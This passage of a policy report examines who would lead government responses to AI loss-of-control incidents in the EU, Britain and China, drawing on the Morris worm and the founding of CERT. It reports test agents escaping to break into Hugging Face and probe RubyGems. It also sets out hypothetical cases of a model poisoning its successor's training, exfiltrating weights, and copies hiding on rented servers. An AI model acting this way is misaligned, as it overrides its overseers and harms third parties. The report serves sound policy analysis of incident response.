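OpenAI's reporting of other incidents is less clear. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. Independent researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted the RubyGems software registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

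News accounts of the German wiki episode contradict each other. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Both articles seem to draw on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have misunderstood him.

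Hugging Face has an office in Paris and may have had its own duties under European cyber law, but no public account lists a French agency among those it notified.

### Whether the Act covers a test that escapes

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but it may not have been required to. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models before they go on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident: Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story* (Küsters 2026) concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty because it happened during an internal test of an unreleased model. Küsters, who works for the think tank cep, calls this a structural gap, since developers do their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

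But the other model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues that OpenAI therefore had a duty to report the incident. This is the better argument, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased prototype was mainly responsible, or that a version of Sol without its usual safeguards was not the product on sale. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the July incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. A developer that tested only unreleased models would have a much stronger case for not reporting.

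The exemption also does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear what this means when a model escapes from a closed environment. Agents on the open internet are acting in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory. That suggests a planned trial, and OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face. A court could reasonably decide that the exemption ends when the agents get out, since the public is then exposed to them, but the wording does not clearly require that.

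### What the AI Office can order

Developers of general-purpose models have had to follow the EU's rules since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. The rules therefore applied in July 2026, but nobody could yet impose a fine under them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out procedures for enforcement cases, appeared in the EU's official journal on July 21.

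The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the office's main powers, which in practice would form a sequence:

1. The office asks for documents and information. The Commission can also interview company staff, according to Fortune (2026).
2. It evaluates the model, with its own staff or outside experts, and can demand access to the source code. It can do this if the documents are inadequate or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert.
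3. It requires the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under the Act, the office may "request" the measures in the third step, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum is much higher than the penalties in the American state laws. No American regulator has a clear equivalent of the third step for a standalone model.

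The Act defines a recall of an AI system to include "disabling the use" of a product customers already have. If that definition also applies to models, the office could make a developer cut off its European customers. But a recall concerns the market, so it may not stop the developer from running the model for its own research. The office's power to require developers to reduce risks is less specific and might cover internal use, but the office has to evaluate the model first.

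The procedure can be quick in principle. A developer normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the AI Office imposes a measure, but in an urgent case the office can act first and hear from the developer afterwards. The seven-day deadline for national authorities doesn't apply to the office, so it isn't obliged to act quickly. The unit responsible is also small. The Next Web reported that it had 36 people when the powers took effect, and Fortune reported an expansion of 38 people.

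The omnibus did not delay these powers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026), the political deal reached in May strengthened the office's enforcement, particularly over general-purpose models and over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission's original proposal would also have made the office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own model. That would help in an incident involving a developer's own coding agent, because one regulator would handle both the agent and the model instead of sharing the work with 27 countries.

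### How the office has used its powers

The AI Office has so far taken only the first step, requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers.

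In October, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their agents (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Virkkunen said the first requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

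The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been and where in the EU they had had effects (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It was still asking these questions months later, though an emergency official would ask them on the first day.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An investigation on that basis would focus on what the companies did before the escapes, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers testing. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

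Uuk describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, including The Future Society, urge EU leaders to take every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about themselves. The Commission's pace is normal for a regulator that expects to defend its decision in court, but any agents still at large could do a lot of damage before it decides.

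### The crisis bodies

Four main EU bodies or arrangements might respond to the effects of a loss of control. They can coordinate governments or send help, but none can order a developer to stop a model.

The **network of national cyber response teams** would probably hear of an incident first. Each member state has at least one computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. The 2022 NIS2 directive requires companies in important sectors to send their national team or authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The teams share technical information across borders and can plan a joint response if one of them asks.

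NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. It does not require a lack of "lawful authority", so it would cover the deleted files in Case B more easily than the main American statutes do, though the damage would still have to be significant.

**EU-CyCLONe**, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, brings together the national officials who manage cyber crises. It deals with large-scale incidents, which overwhelm one member state or significantly affect at least two. Its members agree on a shared assessment of the incident, coordinate their governments' responses and advise political leaders.

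The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, adopted a new cyber blueprint in June 2025. It explains how the different levels work together, with the CSIRTs handling technical work, EU-CyCLONe coordinating operations, and ministers taking political decisions. Member states remain primarily responsible for managing incidents on their own territory. The blueprint is a recommendation, so it does not bind anyone or create new powers.

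At the political level, the Council has the **Integrated Political Crisis Response** (IPCR), which can cover any kind of crisis. Governments used it during the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency, which was Ireland in the second half of 2026, decides whether to activate it fully. Full activation brings ministers, EU officials and outside experts together to prepare decisions. A lighter mode is limited to collecting and sharing information.

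The **Civil Protection Mechanism** organises aid such as generators, field hospitals and rescue teams. A country that cannot cope asks the Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels, which operates day and night, for help, and other countries offer what they can spare. Like FEMA, the mechanism deals with the consequences of an incident, while other bodies deal with the cause.

### Who would make the call

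No public rule appears to require the AI Office to pass an incident report to any of these bodies. Article 55 mentions national authorities only "as appropriate", and it refers to those that supervise compliance with the AI Act, which often do not handle cyberattacks. The cyber networks rely mainly on reports from victims. Another part of the omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would create a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, but the proposal does not seem to have included Article 55 reports.

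Officials could still alert each other informally. The AI Office belongs to the same Commission department as the EU's cybersecurity policy staff, and Virkkunen is responsible for both subjects. The Commission also takes part in EU-CyCLONe during large-scale incidents. It can start the IPCR's information-sharing mode if the Council's secretariat and the EU's diplomatic service agree, after consulting the presidency.

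The most likely caller is therefore a senior official in the AI Office or someone close to Virkkunen. That person would have to recognise a technical report as the start of a crisis, perhaps at a weekend, without an agreed severity scale. A rule requiring the office to share any report in the two-day and five-day categories with EU-CyCLONe immediately would remove some of that uncertainty. The Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI, which Uuk says the AI Office discussed with an advisory group in November, would be a sensible place for such a rule.

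### Case A: a break-in in Paris

Suppose AI agents escape from a Californian developer's test and break into a cloud company in Paris. The company discovers the intrusion on Monday morning. If NIS2 applies to the company, it must warn the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, by Tuesday morning and say whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries. Its exact duties would depend on French law, since France missed the October 2024 deadline for implementing the directive.

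ANSSI would lead France's response. It could help the company and warn the other national teams. If the break-in also seriously affected customers in Germany, EU-CyCLONe could coordinate the two governments. The IPCR and the Civil Protection Mechanism would probably be needed only if the agents disrupted services such as hospitals or the electricity supply.

None of this requires anyone to know that an AI developer was responsible. A week later the developer recognises its model and, as a signatory of the Code, has five days to tell the AI Office. ANSSI then has the victim's account and the AI Office has the developer's, but neither body appears to have a written duty to contact the other.

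The AI Office could now demand logs and, if the model was on sale in Europe, restrict it. If the model was unreleased, its developer would probably cite the research exemption. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office, which is the only European body that can withdraw a model, would have no authority over the model that attacked the company.

### Case C: sabotage inside the developer

In Case C, no European victim would call ANSSI. A model that secretly poisons its successor's training has not yet caused any of the harms in the definition of a serious incident, so the developer probably has no duty to report it. If the model had copied its weights to an outside machine, the developer would have five days to report it. A copy that stayed on the developer's own network might not count as exfiltration.

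The Act's preamble suggests that its rules do not cover a model used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product offered to others or affect people's rights. But developers also use their released models internally. If a released model carried out the sabotage, the Act would already have required the developer to assess the risk of losing control of it, and the AI Office could investigate whether the developer had done so.

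The office might first hear of the sabotage from one of the developer's employees. It has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and tools for complaints and for reports from companies that build on others' models. An employee's warning would let the office ask for records and evaluate the models on sale. The office could also threaten to keep the successor off the European market, which would be a serious loss for most developers.

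The crisis bodies would have little to do, since no service had failed and no country needed help. The AI Office would therefore lead the European response by default. It could prevent the successor from reaching European customers, but the developer could probably keep the saboteur running in California.

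## Britain, China and notification across borders

Britain cannot order a general-purpose model off its market, as the EU's AI Office can. The government decides in advance which department leads in most emergencies, but its published list of 46 kinds of emergency does not include losing control of an AI system. China has included AI in its national emergency plan, although no public text seems to name one body that would take charge. Both countries would also depend on someone abroad to warn them that a foreign model had escaped, and the arrangements for such warnings are still rudimentary.

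### The British list

The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists who assesses the risk, who prepares and responds, and who runs the recovery for each kind of emergency. Often one department does all three jobs, but after a flood in England the environment department leads the response and the housing department leads the recovery. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business for the prime minister, assigns the leads. It usually picks the department already responsible for that area of policy, so the Treasury leads if financial services break down. The lead department coordinates the others, but being named lead gives it no new power over private companies.

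The full table in the UK Government's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2023) has no entry for AI. It leaves out a few risks on national security grounds, so an unpublished AI entry may exist. Thirteen entries cover disruption to critical services, including from cyberattacks and major software failures. The energy department would lead if an AI agent shut down part of the electricity grid, and the Treasury would lead if it froze bank payments, but no published entry makes anyone responsible for the agent itself.

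The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, doesn't fill this gap. In February 2026 the government received a parliamentary question about whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Answering for the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) did not commit to including them. He wrote that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a "chronic risk", the government's term for a medium- to long-term challenge. The science department's AI risk register did include loss of control, but the department does not appear to have published it.

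### Which department would lead

Until the summer of 2026, the science department would have been the obvious lead. In July, Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government would abolish it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works for both the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. In October, the Cabinet Office and a third department, for digital, culture, media and sport, jointly announced AI defence measures.

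Britain's Cabinet Office would probably lead, at least for the first few days. When it is unclear which department should take charge, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister and runs the response until he has chosen one. This rule is useful because officials would not have to argue about who calls the first meeting. But they would still be choosing a permanent lead while the AI agents were active.

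Britain has only recently begun to prepare for a loss of control. Asked in March how the government coordinated its preparations, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) described research but named no coordinating mechanism. In September, Narayan (2026, *Artificial intelligence update*) cited £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are studying how to respond to such incidents, which could spread faster and further than other emergencies.

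### What Britain could make a developer do

AISI has over a hundred technical experts and would naturally advise whichever agency led the response. But Narayan told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) that it tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. It cannot demand a company's logs or order the company to stop a model. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British regulation. The government is considering whether to cover loss of control and near misses through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the bill is mainly meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so it may have little effect on developers.

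Britain's main emergency statute is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 1 gives planning duties to two categories of organisation. The UK Government's *The little amber book* places the emergency services, local authorities and health bodies in the first category, and utilities and transport companies in the second. AI developers are in neither. Ministers can add organisations to the lists, but this would only require a developer to help with emergency planning, not to obey an order to stop a model.

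Part 2 gives the government much stronger powers. It can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or when war or terrorism threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, damage to property, and disruption of energy, money, communications or health services. The regulations can allow the government to confiscate property and can prohibit particular activities, which could presumably include running a model. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate or too slow, and the regulations must be proportionate. They last up to 30 days, but lapse within a week of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them.

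A minister could therefore probably order a data centre in London to switch off a model that was attacking hospitals. The government could also give orders to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It would have little power over a Californian company with no staff or servers in Britain. No government appears to have used Part 2, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody has experience of applying it to a company.

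### China's emergency plans

In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the plans behind this. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The practical detail is in lower-ranking documents.

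China's most detailed guidelines on AI incidents cover generative AI services. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued them in September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. They follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. A separate, non-binding framework by TC260 and the national cyber response team, CNCERT, includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

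The Cyberspace Administration of China is probably the best candidate to lead. It oversees the rules under which many public AI services must register and pass a security assessment before release. It also learns of cyberattacks early because rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident to its provincial offices. However, it could be unaware of a model that a developer uses only internally, as in Case C, because the registration rules are for services offered to the public.

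China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread through its companies and local governments in early 2026, gives some idea of what would happen in Case B. CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or "core production data". The industry ministry issued a separate warning through its vulnerability database, and regulators restricted the agent at state-owned companies and government agencies. An industry alliance told organisations to shut down risky behaviour as soon as they found it. Several bodies acted quickly, but Zhang and colleagues do not identify one that was in charge.

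Chinese officials would find a legal power to stop a model more easily than American officials would. China's Emergency Response Law allows the government handling an accident to restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might worsen the harm. That wording would probably cover a data centre.

Zhang and colleagues mostly want to add preventive measures. They would make registration depend on tests for catastrophic risks and on a "frontier safety policy", in which a developer commits to adopting specific safeguards if its model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They also suggest direct channels between developers and the authorities, and monitoring of computing clusters for models that are copying themselves. Those two suggestions would help most in Case D. They do not propose a lead agency, and they acknowledge that safety policies mainly help before an emergency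 starts.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The two governments had not held one since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

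It is unclear how much the two countries then agreed to. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to a dialogue and that the United States had announced a channel for incidents. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the presidents' Washington summit that month had ended without a formal AI agreement. On October 3, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something the United States would propose. The most likely explanation is that China had agreed to talk but not yet to a particular system.

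On November 10, Bessent again said that the two countries planned to set up a rapid-warning channel (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. There is no public evidence that the channel was working by early December.

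Bessent has said that each side should be able to send warnings about its own models. That works for a model running on its developer's servers, but it is less clear who should send the warning when a model's weights have been released. If an American company modified a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 and then lost control of it, each government could reasonably expect the other to send the warning.

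### The nuclear precedent

Governments have addressed a similar problem for nuclear accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing for more than two days, and by then monitors at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States, China and Britain are parties to it.

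| | Nuclear convention | Planned US and China channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A release of radioactive material, or a likely one, that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | A "serious" incident, with no published definition |
| **Who gives the warning** | The country with jurisdiction over the facility or activity, including a private one | Apparently the country whose model is involved |
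| **Who receives it** | Countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The other government |
| **Contact points** | Each country names one, and it must be reachable at all times | Not public |
| **First message** | What happened, when and exactly where | Not public |
| **Legal force** | Binding, but with no penalty for silence | No published agreement |

The convention's trigger would suit AI quite well because it does not require an attacker or damage abroad, and it applies before a radioactive release if one is likely. The IAEA runs regular exercises, so officials find out in advance whether anyone would respond to a notification.

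But the convention depends on a government admitting to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country gave notice of one.

Notification would be harder for an AI incident than for a nuclear accident. Nuclear operators normally have to report accidents to a national regulator, which can then warn other countries, but American AI developers have no such federal duty. Other countries can detect fallout themselves, but they may mistake copies of a model running on rented servers for ordinary customers.

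### Case D: copies in America, Britain and China

Suppose copies of an American developer's model are running on rented servers in the United States, Britain and China. The copies are paying their bills and have not attacked anyone. The developer discovers them and has to decide whom to tell. Even if it reported them to a state office, someone would have to forward the report to the Treasury before the Treasury could warn Beijing.

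Britain would probably be easy to notify. AISI and the NCSC already work with their American counterparts, so they could hear the same day. No essential service has failed, so none of the published entries for critical services would clearly apply. The Cabinet Office would therefore lead until the prime minister chose a department. The NCSC could ask the cloud company to suspend the accounts. If the company refused, ministers could consider emergency regulations. They would have to explain why copies that had done no harm so far threatened serious damage, though the model's ability to hack might be reason enough.

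Notifying China would be harder. Without a working channel, American officials might do best to contact CNCERT, China's national cyber response team, directly, since such teams are used to exchanging technical warnings. Chinese authorities could then have the servers switched off quickly. But a warning precise enough to be useful would also reveal the location of an American frontier model's weights. Chinese authorities could copy the weights before deleting them, and Washington would have no reliable way to check. American officials might therefore delay the warning while the model's copies on those servers were quiet, which would give those copies time to move.

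If some copies had moved to a fourth country, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not cover that country. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to reach an agreement on AI that year, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The agreement could include a list of contact points like the IAEA's. Governments could set up such a list even if they disagreed about how to regulate AI.

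## The Morris worm and the founding of CERT

Cyber officials already have the kind of international contacts that AI officials lack, because many countries have computer emergency response teams, such as China's CNCERT, that exchange warnings. The first team dates from late 1988, after a student lost control of the Morris worm, a program that spread across the Internet. No American agency was in charge of responding to such an event. Within five weeks of the worm's release, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced CERT, a small team to coordinate the response to future incidents.

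### How the worm spread

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released the worm on November 2, 1988, from a computer at MIT so that nobody would trace it to him. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Newspapers and some officials called this one a virus. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, Morris wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was.

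The worm had four ways into a computer. It exploited a debugging feature that many sites had left on in their mail software, and a coding error in a program for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords, and it used settings that let users of one computer log in to another without a password. Once inside, it looked for more machines to infect. It did not delete or alter anyone's files.

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without being noticed, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy before adding another. He worried that administrators would defeat this check by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would run the check, and copies piled up until machines slowed down or crashed. He had also expected routine shutdowns every week or two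 to clear the copies, but the machines were overloaded within hours.

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) gives a slightly different account of the mistake, based on the worm's code. One worm in seven never checked for others, and a worm that should have given way to another first spent time guessing passwords. On a gateway machine at the University of Utah, the worm drove the number of programs waiting to run to 100 within about an hour, when fewer than ten would have been normal at that time of night.

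### How many computers it reached

Press reports said that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers, a number people still repeat. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), the number reportedly came from applying MIT's infection rate to the whole Internet. MIT estimated that 10 percent of its machines had been infected, and the Internet then had about 60,000 computers. But the proportion of vulnerable machines varied from site to site.

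A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines. Spafford's estimate that it infected less than 5 percent of machines also implies a total below 3,000. Cornell set up a commission to investigate Morris. According to the campus newspaper's account, relayed in *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (Comer 1989), the commission could not confirm the 6,000 figure but concluded that the total was "surely in the thousands". The low thousands therefore seem most likely.

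The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated between $100,000 and $10 million. A computer security trade association claimed about $96 million, which the Cornell commission called "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". GAO noted that nobody had made an official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for collecting the information. Guesses about how many AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 have the same weakness.

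### Fighting the worm over a failing network

Programmers at universities, especially Berkeley and MIT, did most of the work of stopping the worm. By early Thursday they had captured copies and begun taking them apart. Just before 6 a.m. Eastern time, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a first repair for the mail software. The worm could still spread by other routes, and it reinfected a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory after staff had installed the repair. Berkeley had repairs for both software flaws by Thursday night, and most sites were clear by Friday evening.

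The programmers used telephones, but they also relied on electronic mail and bulletin boards carried by the network that the worm was clogging. Spafford's chronology shows how long some of the messages took:

| Message | Sent on Thursday | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, from a Harvard friend whom Morris had telephoned | 3:34 a.m. | Delayed by well over 24 hours |
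| A Berkeley programmer's explanation of the flaw in the user lookup program | 8:07 a.m. | His colleagues did not read it for more than 12 hours |
| Spafford's warning to other administrators | 8:18 a.m. | Reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m. |
| Berkeley's new repairs for both flaws | 7:19 p.m. | Corrupted on the way, and many sites got them only on Friday |

Spafford, of Purdue University, at first mistook the problem for a recurring hardware fault. His machine was so overloaded that he couldn't see the mail that would have corrected his mistake. Many sites disconnected from the network to keep the worm out, but this also prevented them from receiving the repairs. Some administrators found out about the worm from a newspaper or the television.

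Government agencies were mostly behind the universities in responding to the worm. The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military part of the network, learned of the attack from telephone calls because the worm's traffic looked routine to its monitoring. At 11:30 on Thursday morning it cut the links between the military and research networks, but the worm had already crossed them. Los Alamos, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, had no expert on the affected operating system. Its staff received conflicting repairs and could not tell which were reliable or who had written them.

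On November 8 the National Computer Security Center, part of NSA, brought together more than 75 researchers and officials to review the response. The center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) credits an "old boy network" of computer scientists rather than government staff. The network was fast but also lucky, because several experts on the affected operating system happened to be in Berkeley for a workshop that week. GAO found that users elsewhere did not know whom to tell about the worm and that people in different places duplicated each other's work.

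### How DARPA created CERT

The review's participants agreed on 11 recommendations, starting with a national coordination centre that NIST and NSA would support jointly. They also wanted telephone lines for emergency broadcasts, a way to check who had issued a repair, and legal protection for people whose repairs caused damage. They proposed organising a response team in advance so it could start work quickly, because often only the software vendors' developers had the necessary skills.

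The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had built the Internet's first network, was already developing its own plan. In a memo dated the same day, William Scherlis and a colleague proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Generals and admirals would be at the top, with enough authority for the team to respond quickly. Working-level officials would support them, but the "heart" of the team would be elite programmers from industry, government and universities. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) includes the memo.

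On November 14 a Defense Department review team met and favoured a national centre designed by NSA and NIST, staffed day and night and with access to senior decision makers. Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, was on the review team. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that on the same day, Fields ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They agreed to start a response team there. DARPA already sponsored the institute, so work could begin without waiting for Congress. The review team's report then recommended the Pittsburgh project as the "design model" for the national centre.

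The result was the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. Accounts of its founding date differ. GAO puts it in mid-November, while Spafford writes that a separate break-in on the military network on November 29 prompted DARPA to act. DARPA's press release is dated December 6 in the copy printed by Phrack, a hacker magazine, and December 13 in another archive. DARPA most likely decided in mid-November to form the team and announced it on December 6, which was 34 days after Morris released the worm. The second break-in may have hastened the announcement.

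DARPA (1988) gave CERT the job of helping the Internet's research users in emergencies. CERT would connect experts with each other, the affected users and, where appropriate, government authorities. Between emergencies, it would work on finding and repairing weaknesses. DARPA reasoned that no single organisation could employ experts on every kind of computer, so CERT's Pittsburgh office would coordinate people who already had the knowledge. In June 1989, DeHart (1989) described the office's mission as supplementing the ways "informally organized experts" already dealt with emergencies. The office also offered a single point of contact at any hour.

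CERT started with five people and had more than 100 specialists on call. GAO's description of it does not include the proposed top level of generals and admirals. GAO wrote that "CERT has no authority, although it can make recommendations." CERT's officials knew that administrators would follow only advice they trusted. The team expected to rely on DARPA's money until users recognised its value and it found other funding, probably within three to five years.

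CERT gave people someone to call, but it did not settle who was in charge. In its June 1989 report, GAO still found no lead agency for security across the Internet, and recommended that the president's science adviser set up an interagency group. Spafford learned that CERT's charter did not cover emergencies on every network. Its staff hoped the other networks would create similar teams, but he feared this might make coordination harder and cause rivalry.

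### From CERT to CISA

Other teams followed. The Energy Department began setting one up at Livermore in February 1989, and the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* describes a "flurry" of preparations for the next attack. Many of the teams joined an international forum, FIRST, which by 1994 included a British government team. Governments later made such teams a normal part of cyber defence.

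The United States took longer to set up a national team of its own. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security created US-CERT in partnership with Carnegie Mellon. US-CERT later became part of the department's cyber operations centre. Congress created CISA in 2018, and the new agency took over the centre. CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies, which CERT never could, but a private company can still decline its help.

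### The case against Morris

Prosecutors dealt with Morris separately and much more slowly. In March 1989 nobody had been charged, and GAO doubted that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act clearly covered a worm. A jury nevertheless convicted Morris, and in May 1990 the trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. CERT had been operating for more than a year by then, so the government did not need to decide who was to blame before organising help.

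On appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended to cause damage. The Second Circuit disagreed in 1991, holding that the statute as it then stood required only that he intended the unauthorised access. Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorised access to the network. The court replied that he had not used the mail and lookup programs for their intended function. The worm had also guessed passwords to enter computers where he had no account.

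The ruling allowed prosecutors to punish accidental damage, but only because Morris had deliberately broken into computers first. It would probably not help them against a developer whose staff never meant their agents to enter anyone else's computers.

### How far the comparison holds

The worm is a useful precedent because even its author could not stop it once it was loose. As in July 2026, the victims did not know where the program came from, and most of the people who understood it worked outside government. Of the four cases, the worm most resembles Case D, in which copies of a model run on other people's servers. But people noticed the worm because it slowed their machines down, while AI agents that pay for their servers might look like ordinary customers.

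The worm was also much simpler than an AI agent. It had only four ways into a computer, so closing them ended the outbreak. Staff at Purdue found that they could block it by creating a directory with a particular name, because the worm could not try another approach when one failed. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found previously unknown flaws and shared what they learned. If someone had fixed one flaw, the agents would have looked for another.

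The worm was also easier to study. Anyone with an infected machine had a copy of the whole program, and by Friday morning the teams at Berkeley and MIT had turned it back into readable code. Hugging Face had only the traces that the agents left on its systems, because the models were running at OpenAI. An AI response team would therefore depend on the developer in a way that CERT did not depend on Morris. Even OpenAI could not read its models' weights the way the programmers read Morris's code.

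CERT's lack of authority mattered less because most administrators wanted to get rid of the worm. Even so, GAO heard that several software vendors had not supplied repairs more than a month later, and some sites did not install the repairs they had. A developer that wants to keep its model running would have a stronger reason to ignore advice.

### What July 2026 has produced

The July 2026 incident does not appear to have produced an equivalent of CERT. No agency is known to have announced a dedicated response team by August 24, 34 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The October guidance took nearly three months and created no such team. The White House's request for a way for AI companies to flag incidents is closer to what the experts wanted in 1988, but officials have not described a staffed office to handle the reports.

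The government may have set up a team without announcing it, but such a team would be little use to an outside victim. A company that found unknown agents in its network today would probably call the FBI or CISA, and would still have to work out whose agents they were.

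## Proposals for who should lead

After the Morris worm, officials had to design a response team within weeks, but officials dealing with AI have had outside proposals since at least 2024 and now also have several bills. Most researchers describe what the lead agency should do without naming one, and the bills name four different agencies. No existing agency has both the power to order a developer to act and the skill to judge its models, so each candidate would need help from others or a new law.

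### What researchers have proposed

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency preparedness unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. They did not decide where in government to place it. They also suggested that either CISA or the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) regularly interview employees of frontier developers. In their loss-of-control scenario, some employees worry about their company's model but don't know whom in government to contact. Interviews would be a cheap way to reach them, and would help most in Case C, where outsiders cannot see the problem.

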